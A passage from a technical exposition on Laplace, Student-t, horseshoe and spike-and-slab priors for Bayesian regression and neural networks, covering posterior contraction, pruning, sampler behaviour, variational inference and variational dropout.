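On a diabetes dataset with 442 patients and ten predictors, the Bayesian lasso's posterior medians were very close to the lasso estimates, though none was exactly zero. All the lasso estimates fell inside the 95% posterior intervals, while the least-squares estimates fell outside for four of the ten predictors. Maximising the marginal likelihood gave a penalty strength of 0.237 (in units of the noise), with a 95% interval of 0.125 to 0.430, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation for the ordinary lasso had a poorly defined optimum. This is an easy test, though, because the dataset has about 44 observations per coefficient.

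### One scale for noise and signal

The Bayesian lasso does much worse when there are many coefficients and most of them are zero. Suppose we measure $n$ unknown means once each, with unit noise, and only $k$ of them are non-zero. No method can guarantee a squared error of much smaller order than $k\log n$, and the lasso comes close to this with $1/b$ near $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Ideally, the posterior would also *contract* at that rate, meaning that nearly all of its probability would lie within a distance of order $\sqrt{k\log n}$ of the truth.

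Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, proved that it doesn't. Suppose every true mean is zero, and let $b$ shrink with $n$ in any way that keeps $b\sqrt n$ growing without limit. Then for some constant $\delta>0$,

$$E_{0}\,P\Big(\|w\|\le\delta\sqrt n\,\min(b,1)\;\Big|\;y\Big)\to0.$$

With the value of $b$ used for the lasso, the posterior therefore puts almost no probability within a distance of order $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ of the true means. This distance is much larger than $\sqrt{k\log n}$ unless a large share of the means are non-zero.

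With $n=10{,}000$, the lasso's choice is $1/b\approx4.3$. If all the true means are zero, the lasso estimate, which is the posterior's peak, is exactly zero in every coordinate in about 84% of datasets. A draw from the posterior has an average squared coordinate of about 0.11. That is small for one coordinate, but over 10,000 of them it puts the draw about 33 from the truth, so almost none of the posterior's probability is near its peak. For comparison, the benchmark $\sqrt{k\log n}$ would be only about 9.6 even if ten means were non-zero.

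A smaller $b$ doesn't solve this. To bring the typical draw within 9.6, $1/b$ has to rise to about 15, and the estimate of every real signal then falls short by about 15 noise standard deviations. Castillo and colleagues give the same general explanation, that a Laplace prior has only one scale, which has to be small to shrink noise and large to accommodate signals. They attribute the lasso's success to the geometry of the mode, not to its Bayesian connection, and call the posterior useless for quantifying uncertainty. The theorem covers one measurement per coefficient, a much simpler setting than a deep network.

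*Nearly optimal Bayesian Shrinkage for High Dimensional Regression* (2017) later found the problem in regression too, reporting that the Bayesian lasso's posterior does not converge to the true coefficients when error is measured by the sum of absolute differences.

The remedies separate the job of shrinking small coefficients from that of modelling large ones. Castillo and colleagues' own prior draws the number of non-zero coefficients, then which ones they are, then their values from a Laplace density. The Laplace part no longer has to shrink anything to zero, so its scale can stay constant or even grow, and the posterior reaches roughly the lasso's rates. Computing this posterior involves a huge number of possible subsets, which in 2015 limited such methods to hundreds or thousands of predictors. The spike-and-slab lasso mixes a narrow Laplace density with a wide one, and *Spike-and-Slab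 Meets LASSO* (2020) reviews proofs that both its mode and its full posterior are near-optimal in several models. Priors with a separate variance for each coefficient can work without any point mass at zero if those variances have a suitable distribution. *Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem* (2015) establishes the correct rate for the horseshoe and several others.

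### The Student-t's logarithmic penalty

Large signals are a smaller problem for the Student-t. Taking the negative log of its density gives the penalty

$$-\log p(w)=\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\Big(1+\frac{w^2}{\nu s^2}\Big)+\text{const}.$$

The Student-t penalty is approximately quadratic near zero, like weight decay, and grows only logarithmically far from zero. Its pull on a weight therefore fades as the weight becomes large, while the Laplace penalty's pull stays constant. The table gives MAP estimates from a single measurement with unit noise. All three priors have unit variance, and the Student-t has $\nu=3$.

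| Measurement | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 3.59 | 4.07 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 18.59 | 19.80 |

The Student-t prior has almost no effect on the largest measurement. Its MAP estimate is also never exactly zero (unless $y=0$), because its density is smooth at zero, with no corner to hold the estimate there. So neither the MAP estimate nor the posterior is strictly sparse.

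The Student-t penalty is convex only for $|w|<\sqrt\nu\,s$ and concave beyond, so the training objective can have several minima even in this simple problem. With a single unit-noise measurement, the objective is convex as long as $\nu s^2\ge(\nu+1)/8$, a condition the priors in the table meet. With a narrower Student-t of variance 0.1, still with $\nu=3$, a measurement of 4.5 gives two local minima, at 0.13 and 3.30, and an optimiser may end up in either. The minimum at 0.13 is lower, but as the measurement passes about 4.58 the best estimate jumps to about 3.4. A tiny change in the data can therefore switch a weight from being treated as noise to being treated as signal. Tibshirani disliked this instability in subset selection, and the lasso avoids it because its estimate moves continuously. The instability is a real drawback in a linear model, but less of one in a neural network, whose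 training loss is non-convex anyway.

A prior can also have both a corner at zero and a pull that fades as $|w|$ grows. Armagan, Dunson and Lee (2011) proposed a density with a Laplace-like peak and power-law tails, proportional to $(1+|w|/c)^{-(a+1)}$, where $a$ and $c$ are positive constants. Its pull is $(a+1)/(c+|w|)$, which stays positive as $w$ approaches zero, so the MAP estimate can be exactly zero.

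### Williams and the pruning of neural networks

Peter Williams of the University of Sussex applied the Laplace prior to neural networks before the lasso paper appeared. He circulated *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior* as a technical report in 1994, and *Neural Computation* published it in 1995. He wanted to regularise a network and remove its unnecessary connections with a single penalty.

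He argued for the Laplace prior from symmetry. In a network with tanh units, one can reverse the sign of any weight that touches a hidden unit, adjust the others, and get the same function, so the prior should depend only on $|w|$. If one then fixes the mean of $|w|$ and maximizes entropy, $|w|$ has an exponential distribution, which makes $w$ Laplace. The symmetry step is sound, but the Gaussian and the Student-t also depend only on $|w|$. The Laplace comes from fixing the mean of $|w|$, and fixing the mean of $w^2$ would give the Gaussian instead.

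His account of what the penalty does to a trained network is more useful. Write $L$ for the training loss. At a minimum of the penalised objective,

$$\Big|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\Big|=\frac1b\ \text{ if } w_j\neq0,\qquad \Big|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\Big|\le\frac1b\ \text{ if } w_j=0.$$

At the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior, the gradient of the loss has the same magnitude for every nonzero weight, and a weight whose gradient can't reach that magnitude is zero. This is soft thresholding applied to a whole network. With a Gaussian prior, the magnitude is $|w_j|/\sigma^2$, so a weight is zero only where its gradient is zero.

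Williams also removed the need to choose $b$. He gave it a prior proportional to $1/b$ and integrated it out. With $W$ weights and $E=\sum_j|w_j|$,

$$p(w)\propto\int_0^\infty\Big(\frac{1}{2b}\Big)^{W}e^{-E/b}\,\frac{db}{b}\;\propto\;E^{-W},\qquad\text{so}\quad-\log p(w)=W\log E+\text{const}.$$

The gradient of this penalty equals that of the Laplace penalty with $b$ set to the current average absolute value of the weights, so the scale adapts during training. The penalty falls to minus infinity as all the weights go to zero together, so training has to find a useful local minimum instead of the global one.

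An ordinary optimiser almost never lands on an exact zero, so Williams added a procedure for setting weights to zero. When a weight is about to change sign, the algorithm can stop it at zero and check the gradient on both sides. If the objective rises in both directions, the algorithm freezes the weight there permanently and reduces $W$ by one. Without that reduction, the penalty would be too strong for the remaining weights. The algorithm also removes any hidden unit that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing weights, and adds any constant signal the unit still sent to the biases of the next layer.

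He tested this on learning the position of a two-joint robot arm from 200 noisy examples, a problem that MacKay had used with a Gaussian prior. He trained ten networks at each size from 5 to 20 hidden units. Training and test error levelled off at about 13 units, and beyond that the penalty removed the extra connections. In MacKay's runs the training error kept falling as the network grew, so MacKay had to choose the size by a separate criterion. In a follow-up with one output, networks started with 50 hidden units and about as many weights as data points, and kept fewer units when the data were noisier. In 500 trained networks with 20 hidden units, 47% of input weights and 38% of output weights were exactly zero. These problems are small and synthetic, and the results are for single trained networks, with no averaging over a posterior.

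### An L1 penalty from ordinary weight decay

Modern networks train with stochastic gradient descent, and the corner in $|w|$ makes that awkward. A trick that *spred* (2022) traces back to Grandvalet in 1998 avoids the corner altogether. Replace each weight by a product of two, $w=uv$, and apply ordinary weight decay to both factors:

$$\frac{1}{2b}\big(u^2+v^2\big)=\frac1b|uv|+\frac{1}{2b}\big(|u|-|v|\big)^2.$$

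The last term is zero when the factors have equal size, which training can achieve, so at the minimum only the L1 penalty $|w|/b$ remains. The objective is now smooth in $u$ and $v$ but can still have minima where weights are exactly zero. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ at $w=0$, the objective near $u=v=0$ is approximately $guv+(u^2+v^2)/(2b)$ plus a constant, which has a minimum there exactly when $|g|<1/b$, the same threshold as Williams's. Gradient descent then shrinks both factors towards zero without reaching it, so weights below some tiny value must still be set to zero at the end.

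*Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) extends this to $D$ factors. The AM-GM inequality gives $\sum_d u_d^2\ge D\,|w|^{2/D}$, so weight decay on the factors becomes a penalty on $|w|^{2/D}$. For three or more factors, the penalty is non-convex and corresponds to a density proportional to $\exp(-c|w|^{2/D})$, which has heavier tails than the Laplace. The paper proves the equivalence for general networks and works out suitable initialisations and learning-rate schedules.

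The equivalence holds only for the minimum. Weight decay on $u$ and $v$ corresponds to independent Gaussian priors with variance $b$, and the product of two such Gaussians doesn't have a Laplace distribution. Its density is $K_0(|w|/b)/(\pi b)$, where $K_0$ is a Bessel function that is infinite at zero, and its variance is $b^2$, whereas the Laplace's is $2b^2$. Maximising the posterior over $u$ and $v$ gives the lasso, but maximising the posterior density of $w$ in the same model always gives zero, because the prior density is infinite there. Samples of $w$ have the same distribution whether the model is written in terms of $w$ or of $u$ and $v$.

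## How is the posterior computed under these priors?

Most methods for computing a posterior work best when the log density is smooth and curves downwards everywhere, as a Gaussian's does. The Laplace density has a corner at zero, and the Student-t density is nearly flat far from zero. These features cause different problems for different methods.

Some pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are black in every training example. If black is encoded as 0, the weights leaving these pixels never affect the likelihood, so with independent priors their posterior is exactly the prior. This makes them a good test case, because any error on them comes from the inference method and not from a difficult likelihood. They can still affect predictions on other inputs, such as pictures of clothing, where those pixels may not be black. The numbers below assume priors of unit variance, with $\nu=3$ for the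 Student-t.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle with potential energy $U(w)=-\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)-\log p(w)$. Each iteration draws a random momentum $r$ from a standard Gaussian and then simulates the particle's motion in "leapfrog" steps of size $\varepsilon$:

$$r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\varepsilon r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w).$$

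Exact motion would conserve the total energy $H=U+\tfrac12\|r\|^2$. The simulated motion changes it by a small error $\Delta H$, so HMC accepts the end point with probability $\min(1,e^{-\Delta H})$ and otherwise stays where it was. This correction keeps the method exact in the long run, but HMC rejects most proposals if the energy errors are large. Every gradient also needs a pass through the whole training set, which makes HMC too computationally demanding for most networks.

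Under a Laplace prior, the prior's gradient term is $\pm1/b$ and flips sign at zero. For a black-pixel weight, leapfrog is exact until the weight crosses zero. With step size $\varepsilon$ and momentum $r$, the step that crosses adds an energy error between $-\varepsilon|r|/b$ and $\varepsilon|r|/b$, whereas a smooth potential gives an error of order $\varepsilon^3$ per step. Errors from different weights are nearly independent, so the variance of their total over a trajectory of fixed length is proportional to $W\varepsilon^2$ for $W$ weights. The step size therefore has to shrink like $W^{-1/2}$ to keep the acceptance rate steady as $W$ grows. For smooth densities with independent coordinates, $W^{-1/4}$ is enough. *Sampling the Funnel* (Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, 2026) includes this known result in its survey of HMC.

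For 89,400 weights under the Laplace prior alone and trajectories of length 1, the same calculation gives an acceptance rate of about 20% at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 70% at $\varepsilon=0.003$. The kink therefore slows the sampler but doesn't stop it from working. Networks with ReLU units, which output $\max(0,a)$ for an input $a$, have kinks in their likelihood whatever the prior.

The Student-t prior has no kink, but its gradient shrinks toward zero in the tails. The table gives the approximate average number of length-1 trajectories a black-pixel weight takes to return to within one standard deviation of zero.

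| Starting value | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 13 | 30 |
| 100 | 8 | 140 | 3,300 |

The Laplace prior pulls a weight toward zero with constant strength, so the time to return grows in proportion to the distance. The Student-t prior's pull is so weak at a weight of 100 that the weight moves almost at random, and the time grows with the square of the distance. Weights that large are rare at $\nu=3$, so the slowdown is usually moderate, but it is much worse for a Cauchy prior.

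A sampler is geometrically ergodic if its distance from the target distribution shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. *On the Geometric Ergodicity of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2016) shows that when the gradient of $U$ is bounded, HMC can have this property only if the average of $e^{s\|w\|}$ under the target is finite for some $s>0$. The Laplace prior meets this condition (any $s<1/b$ works for a single weight), and the Student-t fails it at every $\nu$. *A Theoretical Comparison of No-U-Turn Sampler Variants* (2026) proves a similar negative result for NUTS, a version of HMC that sets its trajectory length automatically. *Kinetic energy choice in Hamiltonian/hybrid Monte Carlo* (2017) attributes the failure to the combination of the standard Gaussian momentum and a vanishing gradient. A network's posterior may not satisfy the assumptions of these theorems, but any weight that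 the data leave undetermined behaves as in the table.

### Minibatch samplers and the BNNpriors library

Stochastic-gradient MCMC (SG-MCMC) replaces the full gradient with an estimate from a minibatch $B$ of the $N$ training examples. Its simplest form, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds noise to ordinary gradient ascent on the log posterior:

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\Big[\frac{N}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)+\nabla\log p(w)\Big]+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

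The kink in the Laplace prior does almost no harm here. With $\eta=10^{-4}$, the prior moves a weight by about 0.00014 per step and the noise moves it by about 0.014, so the noise mostly hides the sudden change in the sign of the prior's pull. The sampler still explores the tails slowly, for the same reason as in HMC, and small steps make it slower. It usually has no accept-or-reject test, so errors from the step size and minibatch noise stay in the samples.

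Fortuin and colleagues sampled $w$ directly under each prior's density, using a more elaborate minibatch scheme called gradient-guided Monte Carlo. Each chain ran for 60 cycles of 45 epochs (passes through the training data). In every cycle, the learning rate fell from 0.01 to zero, and they added noise only in the last 15 epochs. They saved a sample after each of the last five epochs of each cycle, which gave 300 samples per chain, and discarded the first 50. They ran five chains for each setting, and the main experiments took around 10,000 GPU hours.

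*BNNpriors* (Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2021) describes their code, which is available as a Python library. The library offers HMC and several minibatch samplers, along with Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t, Cauchy and mixture priors. A prior's parameters can have priors of their own, so users can build scale mixtures. Unlike the older stochastic gradient HMC, the recommended sampler can use minibatch gradients and still pass an accept-or-reject test some of the time. As of 2021, the library sampled scales only jointly with the weights, and its developers had not tested it on recurrent or attention-based networks.

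### Have the chains converged?

Chains that start from different points should end up sampling the same distribution. The R-hat statistic compares the variance between the chains' means, $V_{\text{means}}$, with the average variance within a chain, $V_{\text{within}}$. For long chains,

$$\hat R\approx\sqrt{1+\frac{V_{\text{means}}}{V_{\text{within}}}}.$$

The version that Fortuin and colleagues used also splits each chain in half to detect slow drifts and replaces values with their ranks so that outliers don't dominate. A value of 1.00 means the chains agree. Current guidance recommends a value of at most 1.01, although 1.1 used to be acceptable. At 1.10, the chain means differ by about 0.46 of a within-chain standard deviation.

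R-hat on individual weights would be misleading, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the network's function. Fortuin and colleagues therefore computed it for quantities that such swaps do not change, including the loss and the log prior. The table shows part of their results.

| Network and data | Log prior, Gaussian | Log prior, Laplace | Log prior, Student-t | Loss, Student-t |
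|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNN, MNIST | 1.000 | 1.005 | 1.101 | 1.006 |
| FCNN, FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.003 | 1.104 | 1.007 |
| CNN, MNIST | 1.001 | 1.002 | 1.013 | 1.002 |
| CNN, FashionMNIST | 1.002 | 1.006 | 1.013 | 1.009 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.404 | 1.232 | 1.366 | 1.125 |

In the fully connected networks, the Student-t chains have similar losses but different log priors, which depend only on the sizes of the weights. This would happen if weights that the data barely constrain move slowly, though R-hat can't identify the cause. The Laplace chains mix almost as well as the Gaussian ones. For the ResNet, R-hat is poor under every prior, and the Gaussian has the worst R-hat for the log prior, so heavy tails aren't the main problem there. On small regression datasets, R-hat ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 for all three priors, which is too high to compare them reliably.

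Fortuin and colleagues also checked the sampler's temperature, which should equal 1 for the true posterior. The kinetic estimate, the average squared momentum after scaling by mass, agreed well with the target. The configurational estimate, the average of $w_j\,\partial U/\partial w_j$ over the weights, was noisier at low temperatures. It is also a weak check on heavy tails. Under the Student-t prior, a black-pixel weight contributes $4w^2/(1+w^2)$, so weights of 100 and 1,000 both contribute almost exactly 4. Under a Gaussian prior they would contribute 10,000 and 1,000,000, so an error in their size would be obvious from the estimate.

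### Sampling weights and scales together

Another option is to sample each weight together with its random variance $\tau_j$, instead of sampling $w$ under its marginal density. Given the variances, the prior on the weights is Gaussian, with no kink and no flat tail. The horseshoe requires something of this kind, because its density has no closed form. Giving every weight its own variance doubles the number of variables, and the joint distribution has a shape that is awkward to sample.

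Given $\tau$, a weight has standard deviation $\sqrt\tau$, so the joint distribution of $w$ and $\log\tau$ is a funnel, wide where $\tau$ is large and very narrow where it is small. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* (Betancourt and Girolami, 2013) gives the condition for a stable simulation as $\varepsilon\sqrt{c}<2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the step size and $c$ is the curvature of the potential. The curvature in $w$ is $1/\tau$, so the step size must be below $2\sqrt\tau$. The table shows how much $\sqrt\tau$ varies under each mixing distribution, and the largest stable step size at the narrow end.

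| Prior | √τ, 0.1st percentile | √τ, 99.9th percentile | Largest stable step at the narrow end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.25 | 6.4 | 0.50 |
| Laplace | 0.032 | 2.6 | 0.063 |
| Horseshoe, g = 1 | 0.0016 | 637 | 0.0031 |

A layer of 100,000 weights has about 100 with $\tau$ below the 0.1st percentile, and the sampler must use one step size for all the weights. The Student-t prior's funnel is mild because its mixing density falls to zero at $\tau=0$, while the horseshoe's is extreme. A sampler with too large a step can fail to enter the narrow part of the funnel, and Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida warn that its chain may still look well mixed in the usual plots.

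The non-centred parametrisation removes the funnel from the prior. It writes each weight as

$$w_j=\sqrt{\tau_j}\,\beta_j,\qquad \beta_j\sim\mathcal N(0,1),\qquad \tau_j\sim p(\tau),$$

and samples $\beta_j$ and $\tau_j$ instead of $w_j$ and $\tau_j$. The model is unchanged, but $\beta_j$ and $\tau_j$ are independent under the prior. For a black-pixel weight they are also independent under the posterior, so $\beta_j$ is simply a standard Gaussian. The data can bring the problem back. If they fix a weight near some value $\hat w$, then $\beta_j$ must stay close to $\hat w/\sqrt{\tau_j}$, which is a narrow curved ridge. Betancourt and Girolami compared the two forms on a hierarchical model with ten group-level parameters and found the non-centred one more efficient as the data became noisier. In a neural network the data determine most individual weights poorly, which favours the non-centred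 form, and Cui and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues both adopt it.

Gibbs sampling, which updates one group of variables at a time, uses the closed-form distributions of the scales given the weights. For the Student-t prior, one iteration is:

1. For every weight, draw $c_j$ from a chi-squared distribution with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom and set $\tau_j=(\nu s^2+w_j^2)/c_j$.
2. Hold the scales fixed and run an HMC trajectory on $-\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)+\sum_j w_j^2/(2\tau_j)$.

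For the Laplace prior, the first step instead draws each $1/\tau_j$ from its inverse-Gaussian distribution given $w_j$. The second step is ordinary Bayesian inference with a separate weight decay for each weight. Because the scales stay fixed during the trajectory, one can give weight $j$ a mass of $1/\tau_j$, which stops the narrowest scales from limiting the step size. *Adaptive Riemannian Manifold Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Hierarchical Metric* (2026) discusses a more general version, in which changing the mass matrix reproduces the non-centred dynamics.

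Gibbs sampling is slow when many weights share a scale. With 100 weights in a unit, the first step becomes $\tau=(\nu s^2+\|w\|^2)/c$, where $c$ has 103 degrees of freedom and varies by only about 14%. The middle 90% of the prior for $\tau$ spans a factor of 22, so the chain needs many small moves to cross it. Glaubitz and Marzouk (2025), in *Efficient sampling for sparse Bayesian learning using hierarchical prior normalization*, found that Gibbs sampling can fail to explore such posteriors adequately even when every step is easy. They extend the non-centred form by also transforming the scales, so that the whole prior becomes a standard Gaussian. Standard samplers then did much better on their tests, which included deblurring a signal and recovering an image. None of the tests involved a neural network's weights.

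Habscheid and Glaubitz (2026), in *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors*, use the same alternation to find a joint MAP estimate of the weights and scales. They train the network with the current penalties, then set each scale to its optimal value, which for the Student-t is $\tau_j=(\nu s^2+w_j^2)/(\nu+3)$. The resulting decay coefficient is $(\nu+3)/(\nu+1)$ times that of the Student-t density itself, or 1.5 times at $\nu=3$. They alternate because direct training with a heavy-tailed penalty has vanishing gradients in the tails. They leave MCMC for these networks to future work.

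### Mean-field variational inference

Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) gives each weight a Gaussian $q(w_j)=\mathcal N(m_j,v_j^2)$ and adjusts the means and standard deviations to maximise

$$E_q\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\big]-\sum_j\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w_j)\,\|\,p(w_j)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=E_q[\log q-\log p]$, measures how far $q$ is from the prior. Training estimates the likelihood term by sampling $w_j=m_j+v_j\xi_j$, with $\xi_j$ standard Gaussian, and computes its gradient by differentiating through this formula.

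For the Laplace prior the divergence has a closed form, because the average of $|w|$ under a Gaussian does:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log\frac{2b}{v\sqrt{2\pi e}}+\frac1b\Big[v\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;e^{-m^2/(2v^2)}+m\,\mathrm{erf}\Big(\frac{m}{v\sqrt2}\Big)\Big],$$

where erf is the error function. This expression is smooth in $m$ for any $v>0$, so the kink disappears. For large $|m|/v$ the bracket is close to $|m|$, the lasso penalty.

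The Student-t divergence contains the average of $\log(1+w^2/(\nu s^2))$ under a Gaussian, which has no elementary closed form. The usual solution is to estimate it by Monte Carlo, evaluating the log prior at the same sampled weights used for the likelihood term. The estimate is unbiased but adds noise to the gradients. Because the average involves only one weight at a time, numerical integration on a few points would also work.

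One can instead keep the scales and give each $\tau_j$ its own variational factor $q(\tau_j)$, independent of $q(w_j)$. The best factor is inverse-gamma, with the parameters of the Gibbs step but with $w_j^2$ replaced by its average $m_j^2+v_j^2$. Substituting it back turns the Student-t term into

$$\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\Big(1+\frac{m^2+v^2}{\nu s^2}\Big)+\text{const}.$$

This is a closed form, but it replaces the average of a logarithm with the logarithm of an average, which is larger, so the objective overstates the divergence.

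MFVI removes the prior's heavy tail, although the prior still affects how strongly each mean shrinks. The black-pixel weight has no likelihood, so MFVI gives it the Gaussian closest to the prior. That Gaussian has standard deviation 0.89 for the Laplace prior and 0.73 for the Student-t, or 0.58 for the Student-t with separate scale factors. Out of a million such weights, the Laplace prior puts 3,500 beyond ±4, while the fitted Gaussian puts about six there. The Student-t prior puts 6,200 beyond ±4, and its fitted Gaussian puts fewer than one.

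For the horseshoe, Ghosh and colleagues use log-normal factors for the scales. They write each half-Cauchy as a combination of two inverse-gamma variables because standard variational families struggle with Cauchy tails. Fully independent factors lose the dependence between a unit's weights and its scale that produces strong shrinkage, so their structured version fits one Gaussian jointly to a layer's $\beta$ values and log scales. Correlations alone don't solve the problem in the centred form, because even a Gaussian with all correlations fits a funnel poorly, as *Model-Informed Flows for Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows.

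### The Laplace approximation

The covariance of the Laplace approximation is the inverse of the curvature matrix of $-\log p(w\mid\mathcal D)$ at the MAP estimate. The prior adds the following amounts to the diagonal of that matrix:

$$\text{Gaussian: }\frac1{\sigma^2},\qquad \text{Laplace: }0\ \text{ for } w\ne0,\qquad \text{Student-}t\text{: }(\nu+1)\,\frac{\nu s^2-w^2}{(\nu s^2+w^2)^2}.$$

In the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian prior adds a positive constant to the curvature, which guarantees a finite variance in every direction, including those the data don't constrain. A Laplace prior adds no curvature away from zero, and its curvature at zero doesn't exist. For example, the MAP estimate of the weight on an always-black pixel is exactly zero under the Laplace prior, and the weight's true posterior variance is 1. Treating the weight as fixed at zero gives a variance of 0, and if the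 optimiser stops at a tiny nonzero value, the approximation gives an infinite variance.

The Student-t penalty becomes concave once $|w|$ exceeds $s\sqrt\nu$, which is 1 here. About 18% of weights drawn from the prior are beyond that point. The penalty's curvature is 4 at zero, falls to a minimum of $-0.5$ at $w=\sqrt3$, and then rises back towards zero. For the black-pixel weight, the approximation gives a variance of 1/4 because it uses only the curvature at the sharp peak and ignores the tails.

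At a true minimum the full curvature matrix has no negative eigenvalues, even where the prior's curvature is negative. But implementations replace the likelihood's curvature with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which drops the second derivatives of the network and has no negative eigenvalues. The sum of this matrix and the prior's curvature can have negative eigenvalues, and then there is no Gaussian to fit. For example, a weight of 2 has a prior curvature of $-0.48$, so its Gauss–Newton term must exceed 0.48. One could replace the prior's curvature with the adaptive decay coefficient $(\nu+1)/(\nu s^2+w^2)$, which is always positive, but this holds the scales fixed and so leaves out the uncertainty about them. Cheng and colleagues, who use a diagonal Gauss–Newton matrix, ran the Laplace approximation only with priors whose curvature their software supports.

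Deep ensembles need only the gradient of the log posterior, not a divergence or a curvature. Each member is a separate MAP estimate, so the prior acts only as a penalty. If a pixel is always black in the training data, full training therefore sets its weight to zero in every member. Cheng and colleagues also test ensembles whose members repel one another, which restores some spread. Habscheid and Glaubitz, who build ensembles with their alternating algorithm, call ensembling a heuristic because the differences between members reflect the randomness of training as well as the shape of the posterior.

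## Do heavy-tailed priors produce sparse networks?

Laplace and Student-t priors don't produce sparse networks on their own. They make many weights small, but posterior samples never contain exact zeros. A sparse network, with fewer weights to store and multiply, needs either a rule for deleting small weights or a prior that puts positive probability on exactly zero.

Heavy tails do make deleting weights less harmful. Suppose a layer's weights follow the prior and its inputs are independent with equal variance. Deleting some of the weights then removes a share of each unit's input variance equal to their share of the sum of squared weights. The table gives that share for priors of equal variance.

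| Weights deleted | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 50% | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Smallest 80% | 35% | 22% | 16% |
| Smallest 90% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The Student-t prior concentrates the signal in fewer weights than the Gaussian does, but losing 16% of the input variance in every layer would still damage most networks. Priors designed for sparsity shrink weights towards zero much more strongly.

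### Exact zeros from a spike-and-slab prior

The spike-and-slab prior includes each weight with probability $\rho$ and otherwise sets it to zero:

$$p(w)=\rho\,p_{\text{slab}}(w)+(1-\rho)\,\delta_0(w),$$

where $\delta_0$ is a point mass at zero and the slab is an ordinary density, usually Gaussian. Take $\rho=0.1$, a slab of variance 1 and one measurement $y$ of the weight with unit noise. The posterior odds that the weight is nonzero are

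$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\mathcal N(y;0,2)}{\mathcal N(y;0,1)}=\frac19\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,e^{y^2/4}.$$

The probability that the weight is exactly zero is 92% when the measurement is 0.8 and 2% when it is 5, calculated without a threshold.

This posterior is hard to compute for a network because there are a huge number of possible sets of nonzero weights, and because HMC needs a gradient, which a point mass doesn't have. Researchers have therefore mostly used approximations. Charles Blundell and colleagues replaced the point mass with a narrow Gaussian in 2015, and Aliaksandr Hubin and Geir Storvik fitted a variational posterior in which each weight has its own probability of being zero.

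### Variational dropout

In *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Dmitry Molchanov, Arsenii Ashukha and Dmitry Vetrov took a different route. They reported up to 280 times fewer parameters in LeNet networks (small digit classifiers) and up to 68 times fewer in larger convolutional networks similar to VGG, with negligible loss of accuracy.

Their method gives each weight an approximate posterior $q(w)=\mathcal N(\theta,\alpha\theta^2)$, so $\alpha$ is the noise variance relative to the squared mean. The prior density is proportional to $1/|w|$, which makes $\log|w|$ uniform. Writing $w=\theta(1+\sqrt\alpha\,\xi)$ with $\xi$ standard Gaussian, the divergence from the prior is

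$$\mathrm{KL}=-\tfrac12\log\alpha+E\log\big|1+\sqrt\alpha\,\xi\big|+\text{const}.$$

The terms in $\log|\theta|$ cancel, so the penalty doesn't depend on the size of the weight. It falls as $\alpha$ grows, so training adds noise to a weight unless the worse fit to the data outweighs the smaller penalty. Once the noise is many times larger than the mean, the weight only disturbs the predictions, and the likelihood term drives $\theta$ towards zero. Molchanov and his co-authors deleted weights with $\log\alpha>3$, where the noise variance exceeds 20 times the squared mean.

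Ghosh and Doshi-Velez remark that the sparsity here comes from the variational optimisation instead of the prior. The objection that Jiri Hron, Alexander Matthews and Zoubin Ghahramani raised in *Variational Bayesian Dropout: Pitfalls and Fixes* (2018) supports them, because with this prior there is no proper posterior to approximate. Near $w=0$ the likelihood is close to some positive constant $L_0$, and so

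$$\int_{\varepsilon<|w|<\delta}p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,\frac{1}{|w|}\,dw\;\approx\;2L_0\log\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\;\longrightarrow\;\infty\quad\text{as }\varepsilon\to0 .$$

Cutting the prior off at some tiny $\varepsilon$ makes it proper, but the posterior then depends on the cutoff. For a measurement of 3 with unit noise, more than half of the posterior probability lies within 1 of zero once $\varepsilon$ is below about $3\times10^{-17}$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the entire posterior concentrates at zero, whatever the data. The compression is real, since anyone can delete the weights and measure the accuracy again, but the Bayesian explanation of it is much weaker, as is any uncertainty estimate that relies on that explanation.

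### Horseshoe networks and pruning rules

The horseshoe is a proper prior with both a spike at zero and heavy tails, and Ghosh and Doshi-Velez argue that selecting a network's size automatically requires both. An exponential prior on the scales has no heavy tail, so it makes every scale too small and predictions worse. A heavy tail alone does not push the small scales towards zero.

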